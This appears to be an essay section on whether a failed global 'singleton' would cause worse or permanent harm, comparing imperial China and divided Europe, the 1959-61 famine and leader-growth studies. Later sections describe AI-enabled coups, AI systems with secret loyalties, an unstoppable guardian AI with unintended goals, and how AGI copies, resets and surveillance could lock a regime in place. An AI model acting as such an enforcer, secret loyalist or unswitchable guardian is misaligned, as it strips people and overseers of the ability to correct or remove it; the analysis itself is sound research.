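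Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks extinction and permanent collapse are both unlikely but impossible to rule out. In a comment on the script by A Happier World, Belfield argues that a more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that a civilization could regain its capacities while humans remained permanently without power. A world that rebuilt its factories under a lasting tyranny would have recovered only its industry, and archaeologists could not distinguish this from a fuller recovery using population curves.

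### Whether the past is a fair guide

The historical record could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write about it. The fact that every past disaster left survivors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent in each of the last twenty centuries, humanity would have had about an 82 per cent chance of surviving them all. At 10 per cent a century, the chance would have been about 12 per cent, but any historians alive at the end would find the same unbroken record. Near misses provide some evidence because survivors can count them, and Kemp writes that the world has come frighteningly close to nuclear war at least a dozen times. If even one of those crises had led to nuclear war, the twentieth century might not now serve as an example of recovery.

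A milder form of the same bias affects the study of single societies. Rome's heirs preserved its language and laws and celebrated its memory, whereas the Native Americans of the region around Cahokia have no traditions about the city. Anyone who judges by famous cases will overestimate how often societies recover. But other evidence can make collapses look worse than they were. Kings and officials, who had the most to lose, wrote most of the surviving accounts. In one Egyptian lament over the fall of the Old Kingdom, the writer complains that grain has become common property and that people who once had nowhere to sleep now own beds. Peasants who move away from a ruined city also leave few traces, so migration can look like mass death.

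Both biases matter less than the change in what kinds of disaster are possible. According to A Happier World, no collapse in history killed more than 20 per cent of the world's population, so nobody has seen what happens to civilization after a larger loss. *Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would require events that were very improbable in the past or are unprecedented.

Bostrom's five correctives all act on a state that has gone wrong, so they do nothing to stop a pathogen or the smoke from burning cities. In the fourteenth century, rats on trading ships carried plague across the borders of many independent states, and a modern virus can travel by air. Around 1200 BC, a network of trading states in the eastern Mediterranean and Near East collapsed in under a century, though no single ruler governed them. Smoke from a nuclear war could make farming impossible across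 the Northern Hemisphere, including in countries that took no part. Rodriguez expects parts of the Southern Hemisphere to escape the worst of it, so geography would give some protection that political independence would not.

Kemp thinks many past collapses benefited ordinary people, but expects the next one to be much worse. In a *Guardian* interview, *'Self-termination is most likely'* (2025), Kemp points out that elites fight to keep their position during a collapse, and that they now have nuclear weapons instead of swords and muskets. People in the past could also return to farming or foraging when a state fell, whereas most people today depend on distant suppliers for their food. On this view, the world is no longer made up of separate societies, despite its many governments, because it already has one connected economy.

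Independent states can reduce shared dangers by agreement. Somin cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced ozone-destroying pollution, and argues that a few major powers could deal with most greenhouse emissions in the same way. That approach suits problems caused by a few large countries better than it suits pandemics, because an outbreak can begin in any country, and the rest of the world then depends on how quickly that country responds.

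The premise that decentralized failures stay partial is well supported for bad governments but much less so for pandemics and nuclear war. The premise that civilization recovers from them is well supported for losses up to the scale of the Black Death. For larger losses, it rests on estimates such as those of Rodriguez and Jehn, who both call their own figures rough.

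## What unified empires and divided regions show about the size of disasters

If concentrated power makes disasters larger, unified empires should have suffered worse ones than divided regions of about the same size. The usual comparison is between China and Western Europe, whose farming zones cover similar areas. A single authority ruled China for a total of 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800, while after Rome fell nobody held a large part of Europe for more than a few decades. By 1300 Europe had 114 independent states.

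### Unified China and divided Europe

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, use a model to compare one empire with two rival states. People live evenly spaced along a line. An invader may strike at one end or both, and does less damage farther inland. Each ruler chooses where to put the capital and how large an army to keep, and the army is weaker farther from the capital. Rulers maximize the revenue left after paying for the army, and they protect people only because a revolution breaks out if too few are safe. An empire therefore protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolution, or fewer if it can keep the rest quiet with lower taxes. Two rival states have to arm against each other even when no invader exists, and their armies can protect more people than the empire's army would.

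In the model, population grows in proportion to the income people have left. Let Y be income after the taxes that rival states charge, R the empire's tax cut, and D_E and D_F the damage an invasion does to the empire and to the divided continent. In peacetime, growth is proportional to Y + R in the empire and to Y in the divided continent, so the empire grows faster. During an invasion, growth is proportional to Y + R − D_E in the empire and to Y − D_F in the divided continent, so the empire does worse if D_E exceeds D_F by more than R.

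The historical record broadly fits this. In 1750 the average European state collected 58 grams of silver per head in tax, or 27 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence, while China collected 11.8 grams, or 6 per cent. China's population fell by about a third between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest, and by up to a quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed in the following century. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one continent-wide population collapse, the Black Death. Before 1750, five wars in China and two in Europe each killed more than five million people, mostly through hunger and disease.

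The timing is the best evidence that politics mattered. The populations of China and Europe fluctuated to a similar degree before AD 400, when empires ruled both regions, and between 400 and 600, when both were divided. The size of the fluctuations differed only after China had reunited while Europe remained divided.

All these figures are rough, and those from collapsing empires are especially misleading because officials stop counting. Official records show China's population dropping from over 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty fell in the third century, but a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million.

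A more serious difficulty is that China had more dangerous neighbors. The nomads of the steppe to its north could outmaneuver its infantry and retreat where no army could follow, and every major invasion of China before 1800 came from there. Ko and colleagues find that this danger encouraged unity. Over about two thousand years, each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point rise in the long-run chance that a single state ruled China. The steppe may therefore have caused both the unity and the disasters, so the comparison cannot establish how much a divided China would have lost. The model's prediction that population varies more under an empire also assumes that the empire faces the worse threat.

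The Mongol conquest is the most dramatic case, but it is a doubtful example of an empire's own fragility because China was not united when the Mongols arrived. The Jurchen, earlier invaders, held the north and the Song dynasty held the south, and the Mongols conquered them in turn. The loss of a third of the population shows how destructive it can be to create an empire by force. Better examples of fragility are the rebellion of 755, in which the frontier general An Lushan turned on the Tang dynasty he served, and the fall of the Ming in 1644, when Chinese rebels took the capital before the Manchus did. In both, a failure within one government brought war to much of the country.

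An empire that faces no serious rival may also let its defenses decay. The Qing dynasty destroyed the last great nomadic power in the 1750s, and Qing military spending then fell in real terms for about a century. When the Taiping rebellion broke out in 1850, the regular army could not contain it, and the war killed at least 20 million people.

### Bad decisions at the center

Invasions and rebellions have many causes, so they are a poor measure of the harm that one bad decision can do. A familiar example is the Ming court's decision to end its voyages after the admiral Zheng He had led seven large fleets between 1405 and 1433, some of which reached East Africa. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), used the episode to argue that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation", whereas Columbus could find a backer in Spain after Portugal turned him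 down.

Historians now doubt much of this story. The fleets were mainly displays of power along routes that merchants already knew, so the court did not abandon a program of discovery by ending them. They were expensive, and the court needed the money for the Mongol frontier. Chinese seafaring also continued. The dynasty had banned private overseas trade as early as 1371, before the first voyage, but merchants evaded the ban on a large scale, and in 1567 the government legalized much of the trade. It is hard to show that the country lost much when the state ended its own expeditions.

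The Qing evacuation of the coast did far more harm. In 1661 the court ordered people along the southeastern coast to move inland, in many places by 15 to 25 kilometers, to cut off supplies to the Zheng family, whose forces had withdrawn to Taiwan. Soldiers destroyed villages and boats. By the usual account, about 16,000 people left the district that included what is now Hong Kong, and fewer than 1,700 came back when the court relaxed the order there in 1669. The court lifted the remaining restrictions after conquering Taiwan in 1683. No province could refuse the order, so one policy ruined well over a thousand kilometers of coastline. But the interior escaped the destruction, and overseas trade revived soon after the ports reopened.

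The deadliest case is the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. Meng, Qian and Yared found that even after the government took its share of the grain, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death. During the famine, but not in other years, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person.

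They attribute this to the procurement rule. The government set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. It could not easily change the quota when a harvest was smaller than expected. The table shows the effect with invented numbers for two regions with equal populations.

| Region | Normal harvest | Fixed quota | Left in a normal year | Left if the harvest falls by a fifth | Left if the quota falls with the harvest |
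|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile | 200 | 90 | 110 | 70 | 88 |
| Poor | 130 | 20 | 110 | 84 | 88 |

If each region needs 75 to survive, people in the fertile region starve even though the two regions together have 154 and need only 150. A quota that fell with the harvest would have left both regions with enough.

Officials had exaggerated the harvests of those years, so Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, soil, land and population. They also judged how badly each county had suffered by the number of people born around the famine who were still alive in 1990. They roughly calculated that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. An earlier study attributed about 16 per cent to political radicalism, which raised the amount of grain taken from some regions. Other factors, including bad weather and the diversion of labor and materials to industry, could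 account for some of the remaining deaths.

A similar rule was in force throughout the 1950s and 1960s, but it did not produce mass starvation until harvests fell sharply. By then the state had removed the usual protections by banning private grain stores and private trade and preventing peasants from leaving. The central government had become the only insurer of everyone's food, so its mistake became a common-cause failure. More than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in non-market economies like China's. Famines have occurred under markets too, as in Bengal in 1943, when rural laborers could not afford food from regions that had a surplus.

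The famine is also evidence that a central failure does not harm everyone equally. Death rates differed between provinces far more than in ordinary years, and some counties suffered much less than others. Meng and colleagues think the quotas were inflexible because the state was weak and political tension made communication difficult. An authority with better information might avoid that mistake if the people reporting to it were not afraid to send bad news.

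### Why concentrated decisions widen the spread

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah 1991) gives a general reason to expect more extreme results, good and bad, in centralized societies. Everyone in authority makes mistakes, some more than others, and nobody can fully tell beforehand who will do the job well. Sah compares a society to a fortune divided equally among investment managers who are picked at random and work independently. The expected return is the same however many managers there are. But with one manager, the whole fortune depends on that person's skill and luck, while with many, the good and bad results partly cancel out.

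If n independent managers share a fortune equally, and each one's return has a standard deviation of σ (how widely results spread around their average), the whole fortune's return has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose that differences in rulers' quality change a country's growth rate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that results follow a bell curve. A single ruler then has a 2.3 per cent chance of lowering growth by 4 points or more. If four people share power equally and act independently, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. If the four tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, it is about 0.6 per cent. Sharing power still helps, but the shared mistakes remove most of the protection, as in the earlier example of ten regions with shared answers.

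The same reasoning gives centralized societies more very good results. Sah's examples are Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and Uganda under Idi Amin.

Very bad results matter more if some losses are hard to reverse. Suppose a society's performance drops sharply once its capital, including its people's skills, falls below a threshold. Sah argues that one bad dictator can then do enough damage that the country performs badly for many periods. Because very bad results are more likely under centralization, the centralized society tends to fall further behind over time, even if central decisions are otherwise more efficient. Armstrong's worry about permanent tyranny is an extreme case in which society never gets back above the threshold.

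Sah considers two arguments for centralization. The first is that a single authority can coordinate and produce on a larger scale, as Soviet planners hoped when they collectivized farming. Sah replies that coordination requires communication, which takes time and distorts information, so beyond some point more coordination does harm. The second argument is that a society with only a few powerful posts can fill them more carefully. The Chinese empire chose its officials by examination for centuries, and emperors sometimes supervised the examinations themselves. But candidates can be coached to pass tests, and the qualities a society needs change faster than its tests do. The spread of outcomes can widen further when powerful people also choose their own successors. In a model by Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, a bad manager who appoints many others does far more lasting damage than one who appoints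 a single replacement.

The theory concerns the number of independent decision-makers, not the number of states. A democratic world government might have many people and institutions that could correct one another, while a world of many unequal, autocratic states might depend on very few people. With five equal and independent powers, the standard deviation for the world is 45 per cent of what it would be under one ruler. If one of the five holds 60 per cent of the power and the others 10 per cent each, it is 63 per cent.

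### Dictators and growth rates

Economists have tested Sah's idea mostly on growth rates. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth varied more in centralized countries, both between countries and within the same country over time. The best and the worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. According to Caplan's Econlib post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the study found a variance 4.5 times larger among dictatorships, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, confirmed the pattern with data on 184 countries going back to 1789. Monteforte and Temple (2020) found it in long-term growth even after excluding the richer countries, with the greatest uncertainty in closed autocracies.

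The result doesn't hold in every sample. Ponczek and Mattos (2009), in *Institutions and economic volatility*, studied former European colonies and controlled for the risk that governments would seize property, which they estimated from the death rates of early settlers. They found no extra volatility in the more centralized countries, so insecure property rights may explain some of the pattern. Caplan, on the other hand, thinks that accurate figures for communist countries would show even more variation, because the official ones hide economic disasters.

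A wider spread among autocracies doesn't prove that the autocrats caused it, since poor and unstable countries may be more likely to have dictators. To address this problem, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, identified 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident, at times unrelated to the state of the economy, and compared growth in the five years before and after each death. They left out assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke.

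Growth changed more after these deaths than it usually does between periods. The estimates imply that replacing a leader with one who is better by one standard deviation raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was largest for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Growth was about as likely to fall as to rise after a death, as expected if the quality of the next leader is partly a matter of luck. The effect disappeared when Jones and Olken repeated the test with false dates five or six years before the deaths.

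Mozambique is one of their most striking cases. Income per head shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in an air crash in 1986. Over eleven years that would amount to a loss of nearly 60 per cent. After his death, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year. Machel had nationalized land and set up a one-party state, but most Portuguese settlers had also fled, and Rhodesia and then South Africa backed the rebels in a guerrilla war. Neighbors can therefore worsen a state's failure as well as limit the damage it does.

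Identifying which leaders were responsible for good or bad results is much harder. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated 650 leaders' contributions to growth and could distinguish only about 45 of those contributions from zero. Autocrats were no more common than democrats among those 45 leaders. The underlying quality of leaders varied more in autocracies, but growth there also varied more for other reasons, which makes a leader's own effect harder to detect. Rulers therefore probably account for less of the variation in growth than the raw figures suggest.

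Among autocracies, limits on rulers seem to raise average growth more than they reduce its variation. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) divides autocracies into those where one person or a small elite holds power and those with stronger institutions, such as a ruling party. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 1.37 per cent a year under personal rule, 2.31 per cent in the institutionalized autocracies and 2.4 per cent in democracies. A one-point gap in annual growth compounds to a 64 per cent difference over fifty years. Yet growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. If a singleton resembled these autocracies, strong institutions might let it grow as fast as a democracy but still leave it with a greater chance of very bad decades.

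The growth figures give reasonable support to Sah's claim about spread, but they cover bad decades and include no case in which a whole civilization failed. All the countries in these studies could trade with others that were doing better. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in civil or foreign wars when leaders died, although wars are rare enough that the study could have missed a change.

### Wars that division made possible

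The presence of other states made the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) more destructive, although the severity argument usually counts it as a safeguard. The war began as a revolt in Bohemia, part of the Holy Roman Empire, which was by then a loose federation of German states. Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France intervened, partly to stop one another from gaining an advantage. The German lands lost perhaps a fifth to a third of their people. Ko and colleagues count it as the only European war before modern times whose death toll matched those of China's worst wars.

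The world wars repeated this on a larger scale. In 1914, alliances drew most of Europe into a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and the war killed 15 to 20 million people. The Second World War killed about 70 million, and no war within a unified empire has killed more. Neither world war could have taken that form under a single effective government, since both depended on independent states with their own armies.

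Empires often suppressed such wars. The Tokugawa shoguns came to power in Japan after about a century and a half of civil war and then kept the peace for more than two centuries. The model of Ko and colleagues partly explains this, since an empire without rivals does not need to maintain armies against them. But unity did not reliably prevent mass killing. The Taiping war killed roughly 2 per cent of the world's people inside one country, a larger share than died in the First World War.

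The best-known modern case for fragmentation is about economic growth, so it does not settle whether fragmentation limits disasters. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe became rich because nobody managed to rebuild a single empire there. Competing states left more room for inventors, merchants and dissenters, since a ruler who suppressed them could not stop them from working elsewhere. Scheidel treats the continent's constant wars as one of the harms that came with this competition. Ko and colleagues suggest a link between growth and safety. Before modern times, people carried most technical knowledge in their heads, so a population collapse destroyed skills much faster than growth had created them. Fewer collapses would then have helped Europe to keep its inventions.

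But the same competition produced deadlier weapons. European states improved their guns and ships to defeat one another, and the American atomic bomb project began out of fear that Germany would build the weapon first. A region could gain from rivalry for centuries and still end up at greater risk of destroying itself, as Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis would predict.

### Empires that were not singletons

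No empire has governed the whole world, and outsiders took part in both the disasters and the recoveries described here. All of the deadliest Chinese wars before 1750 involved nomads or people of nomadic origin. A world government would have no outside nomads to invade it, so the kind of fragility that Ko and colleagues measured would largely disappear, although rebellion and internal collapse would remain. In 1961, China began to buy millions of tons of grain from Canada and Australia to relieve its famine. A world government that had made the same mistake everywhere would have had no outside supplier.

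Besides Tokugawa Japan, Armstrong's *Singleton* lists as isolated societies China in some periods and the heart of the Roman Empire when its citizens believed nothing beyond their borders mattered. It also lists isolated villages, where everyone watches everyone else much as a world government might watch its population.

Even Tokugawa Japan only partly resembled a singleton. It traded with the Dutch and Chinese at Nagasaki, and about 260 lords governed their own domains under the shogun. Famines in the 1780s and 1830s killed hundreds of thousands of people, but they hit some domains much harder than others. Some lords had stored grain, and some refused to let grain leave their domains while people in neighboring ones starved. So Japan had both the local variety that can keep a disaster partial and the failures of cooperation that a central government is supposed to overcome.

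Past empires also had difficulty enforcing their orders over long distances. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter to carry supplies for a march of 18 days, and three porters for 31 days. In the model of Ko and colleagues, this loss of strength over distance gives several states their advantage over an empire when enemies attack from more than one side. Modern transport has reduced this loss, and an AI system that could watch and act everywhere might almost eliminate it. A world-sized state would then be easier to hold together, but local people would also find it harder to evade harmful orders the way Chinese merchants evaded the Ming ban on overseas trade.

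## How a failed singleton could become permanent

A singleton that fails may later improve or lose its power, so the fourth premise of the severity argument, that a singleton's failure tends to be permanent, needs its own defense. A singleton can fail in at least five ways, and some of these failures would probably not last.

### Five ways to fail

A singleton may be bad from the start. The winner of a war might set up a world tyranny and call it protection, or engineers might give a guardian AI goals they did not intend. A tyranny that relies on human soldiers and officials has the same weaknesses that ended earlier tyrannies, but a superintelligent AI that nobody can switch off could be permanent from its first day.

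A small group may capture a singleton that began well. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, points out that a totalitarian movement could take over a powerful global institution without force, as such movements have taken over democracies. AI offers new ways to capture an institution. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the AI abilities needed for a coup.

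The singleton's goals may drift until it no longer serves its original purpose. Drift alone doesn't make this loss permanent, because the singleton can also drift out of a bad state. The loss becomes permanent if the drift stops while the singleton is in a bad state, for instance because its rulers at the time find a way to lock in their own values.

A singleton may also protect civilization successfully but stop other kinds of change. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain that an institution that feared any change in its values could halt progress in philosophy, and even in technology, to avoid any question its founders had not already considered. Such a freeze could last until a disaster ended it. For example, a society that had stopped developing technology might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

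Finally, a singleton may break up into many powers. A war during the breakup could kill enormous numbers of people, but the survivors would again have the rivals, refuges and foreign examples that limit damage in a decentralized world. Unless the war destroyed civilization, this failure would be temporary.

Being a singleton is therefore not enough to make a failure permanent. *What is lock in* cites a definition by the physicist Riedel, under which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time. The agency has to stay supreme and also keep the same values. If the designers of a protective singleton let it change, it could be captured or drift, but if they prevent change, they preserve whatever mistakes they made at the beginning. Clauses that make its authority expire are one attempt to avoid this dilemma.

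Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the future becomes locked in at some point if people could not have predicted it before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards. William MacAskill supports this probability-based definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He argues that a definition based on whether anyone *could* change the situation would exclude a central case, rulers who are able to change society but never will.

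### How an AI could hold a regime in place

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have destabilized states: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favored new values, and rebellion. They argue that AGI would allow an institution to block all four, but they say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They assume AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but they don't assume superintelligence.

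MacAskill gives a simple example in which one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever. The dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI control of the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's ruling in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places. Every so often it reloads the original version and uses it to check that the working versions, which have learned and changed, still have the same goals.

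If a regime's goals are stored in an AGI as well as in a text, later generations could ask how those goals apply to new situations. People still follow the Bible, but nobody can ask its writers what they would have thought about modern technology. An AGI that had questioned a regime's founders at length could answer such questions on their behalf. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever it had to interpret the American constitution.

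Digital storage also allows exact copying. If errors are random, a system can keep several copies of each piece of data and accept the majority version. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 in a million, and with five it is about 1 in 100 million. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by doing each step several times. If a calculation has w steps, the protected version needs a number of steps proportional to w log w, so squaring the length of the calculation only doubles the extra work per step.

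This protection works only if errors are independent, which they would not be if a meteor hit the computer. The institution would therefore store copies of its data and AI systems around the world, along with the resources it needs to rebuild, so that only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy it. Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A regime that faced only that risk would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million. Finnveden and colleagues expect a society run by AI to face less risk, since a pandemic would not infect machines, and stored or nuclear energy could replace sunlight during the dark years after an eruption.

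Exact copying can't prevent every change of goals, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may alter what it wants, as it does in humans. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could run several unchanged copies of the original AI for each important decision, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and compare their verdicts. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned more, and the institution could often reset working systems to an earlier, tested state. If the copies still disagreed, it could choose a safe compromise and keep its systems away from the question in future.

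The enforcer also replaces the people on whom a human ruler depends. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police start them or stand aside, and AI systems loyal to the regime would do neither. They could also watch the whole population. By a rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which would reduce the yearly cost to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone, because it would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its power, or escaping into space.

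An AI has no lifespan, so a regime led by one would not face the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime might even choose the values of the next generation. MacAskill thinks that people under a permanent dictator would probably support the regime because they would have been designed to, so it would not need constant surveillance.

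Removing death would do little to make a regime permanent without loyal enforcers. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Evidently, most dictators lose power in other ways. Caplan gives succession much more weight, but his argument concerns totalitarian states, which are rare and have already crushed most opposition.

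A singleton has no foreign rivals, so it lacks the pressure that Caplan thinks brought down communism. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he identifies the technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" and the political danger as movement towards world government. A superintelligent guardian of the whole world would combine the two.

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption solid, and those about aligning an AI and keeping it aligned somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely if necessary. They think stability for a trillion years is also more likely than not to be feasible, although an encounter with aliens could end it.

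The mechanism could also make democratic voting or a ban on certain weapons permanent, and Finnveden and colleagues note that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out for good. But the mechanism would protect an error as effectively as a success, which is what matters for the severity argument.

### From ten years to forever

No regime would need all of this technology at once. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those ten years to make another twenty in power very likely, and those twenty to make another forty very likely. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks a regime might pass the point of no return well before the means of permanent control existed.

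A tyranny that is insecure at first can still pass through these stages to permanence, but only if its risk of overthrow falls fast enough. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years. If the chance stays at 10 per cent for every decade, the tyranny has only about 1 chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the chance is instead 10 per cent for each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before, the tyranny has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, which would take about ten thousand years. It would still fall eventually. If the chance also halves from one stage to the next, the tyranny has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

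Working in stages also makes it easier to begin. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruling group could spread the work over time, learn how to build stable AI as it went along, and decide later which values to fix. Nobody would have to make a single decision to rule forever, and the group might at first want only to survive. AGI could bring many wars and shifts of power within a single human lifetime, so leaders who hoped to die peacefully in office might have to make their institutions far more stable than today's. After that, a little more effort might extend the group's control for much longer.

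A protective singleton would complete the early stages by doing its job. MacAskill observes that widespread surveillance could help rulers secure their power and also reduce risks such as widely accessible bioweapons. A singleton that monitors every laboratory, controls the most destructive weapons and prevents anyone from building a rival already has most of what a permanent tyrant would need. People who captured it would inherit these capabilities, which an ordinary dictator would have to build against opposition.

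Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent with cruder methods. MacAskill's examples include the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. People who try to make their values permanent may not think they are doing wrong. A liberal government might think it reckless to leave fascists a chance of one day taking over, and a fascist government would reason the same way about liberals.

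### What the probability estimates measure

Published estimates of the likelihood of a permanent tyranny differ widely, mostly because they are about different events. In his 2008 chapter, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would form within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He would lower this figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one.

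80,000 Hours puts the chance of "stable totalitarianism" below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. For that to happen, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself by eliminating external rivals, internal resistance and political change. As part of the calculation, 80,000 Hours guesses that a dictator who had the technical means and tried to entrench himself would have a 5 per cent chance of success. It calls the calculation highly simplified and is very unsure of the numbers.

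*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives the highest overall estimate, about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. More than half of the risk involves heads of government. The two most likely scenarios are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI and that an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Scenarios that involve only a company's leader are less likely, at about 8 per cent in total, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it. The ranges are wide, and they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

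| Source | What would have to happen | Conditions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government forms within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | None | 5% |
| Caplan | The same | The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | A totalitarian regime entrenches itself over much of the world, within about a century | None | Below 1% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future | Superintelligence this century, and AI that reliably obeys | About 23% |

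The 23 per cent estimate can't be compared directly with the 1 per cent estimate, because it assumes that both of nonplus's conditions hold. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that should count only about 11 or 12 per cent from such scenarios, plus whatever risk there is without them. The conditions also push the figure up, because AI that reliably obeys is less likely to take over by itself but is an ideal tool for a small group that wants to. Control by twenty people would not necessarily be bad, since they might be kind or might hand their power back. The two other estimates count only totalitarian regimes, so they might miss a dictator whose contented subjects had been designed to love him.

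The severity argument depends on the chance that a protective singleton's failure would be permanent, given that it fails, and none of these numbers measures that. Caplan's 25 per cent is the closest, because it at least assumes a single world state. 80,000 Hours' estimate is low partly because the organisation expects the rest of the world to resist a dictator. Under a singleton there would be no rest of the world to resist, so the organisation's 5 per cent guess for successful entrenchment would probably be too low for a captured guardian.

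### Reasons to doubt permanence

Armstrong reads history as evidence that dictatorships are unstable. In *Singleton*, he adds that regimes seem most likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent change, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. If this pattern held for a singleton, the risk to its subjects of a severe turn for the worse would fall over time.

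Much of that history would not apply to a singleton. Armstrong himself sets popular revolutions aside because a tyranny with mass surveillance should be able to survive them, and he wonders whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France. The best evidence for his view is regimes that improved from within, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin. Those changes came from successors, so they would happen again only if the singleton had successors who were free to choose differently. Stalin and Mao each ruled for more than 25 years before their deaths brought relief. If a new regime is at its worst in its early years, and MacAskill is right that ten secure years might let it secure twenty more, it could fix its values in place before it became less harsh.

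Armstrong also had the impression that surveillance had so far done little, since Britain's many cameras had led neither to the repression critics feared nor to the promised fall in crime. But somebody has to watch the footage, and few governments could afford to have a person watch every citizen. AI would remove that limit. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could also help resistance movements share information. This is a reason for hope while a tyranny is still forming, but it would matter much less once the regime controlled the technology.

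MacAskill concedes that a world dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on what is right, so a dictatorship does not settle the future completely. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an economic argument that makes such a change of heart seem likely. Most people have at least a weak wish to do good. Someone who owned a galaxy would gain almost nothing from one more luxury, so even a weak wish might end up directing nearly all of their spending.

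According to the essay, the ruler may have selfish wants that never run out, such as living as long as possible, or may sincerely serve a mistaken ideal, for example by building endless temples to a favorite god. A dictator might also learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on having to justify oneself to opponents, which a dictator never has to do. He also thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Future dictators might be able to edit their own minds, so a zealot could choose to be unshakeably certain of a religion.

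These replies show that a ruler's change of heart is unreliable, but they don't show that it is rare, and an immortal ruler would have many chances to change over thousands of years. The objection is strongest against regimes with a living human ruler who can still change the rules, and has little force against a constitution that an AI enforces after its founders are gone. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its own founders could never change.

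Unforeseen shocks have ended many regimes, and an advanced AI's backups and forecasts would not prevent every shock. MacAskill expects shocks to become rarer, because a civilization that has made every major discovery has no new inventions to upset it. Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about outside threats is cybersecurity. A hack that would do limited damage in a world of many systems might cripple a world that depends on one. Such a common-cause failure could free people from a tyranny, but it could also destroy the systems that kept them fed and safe.

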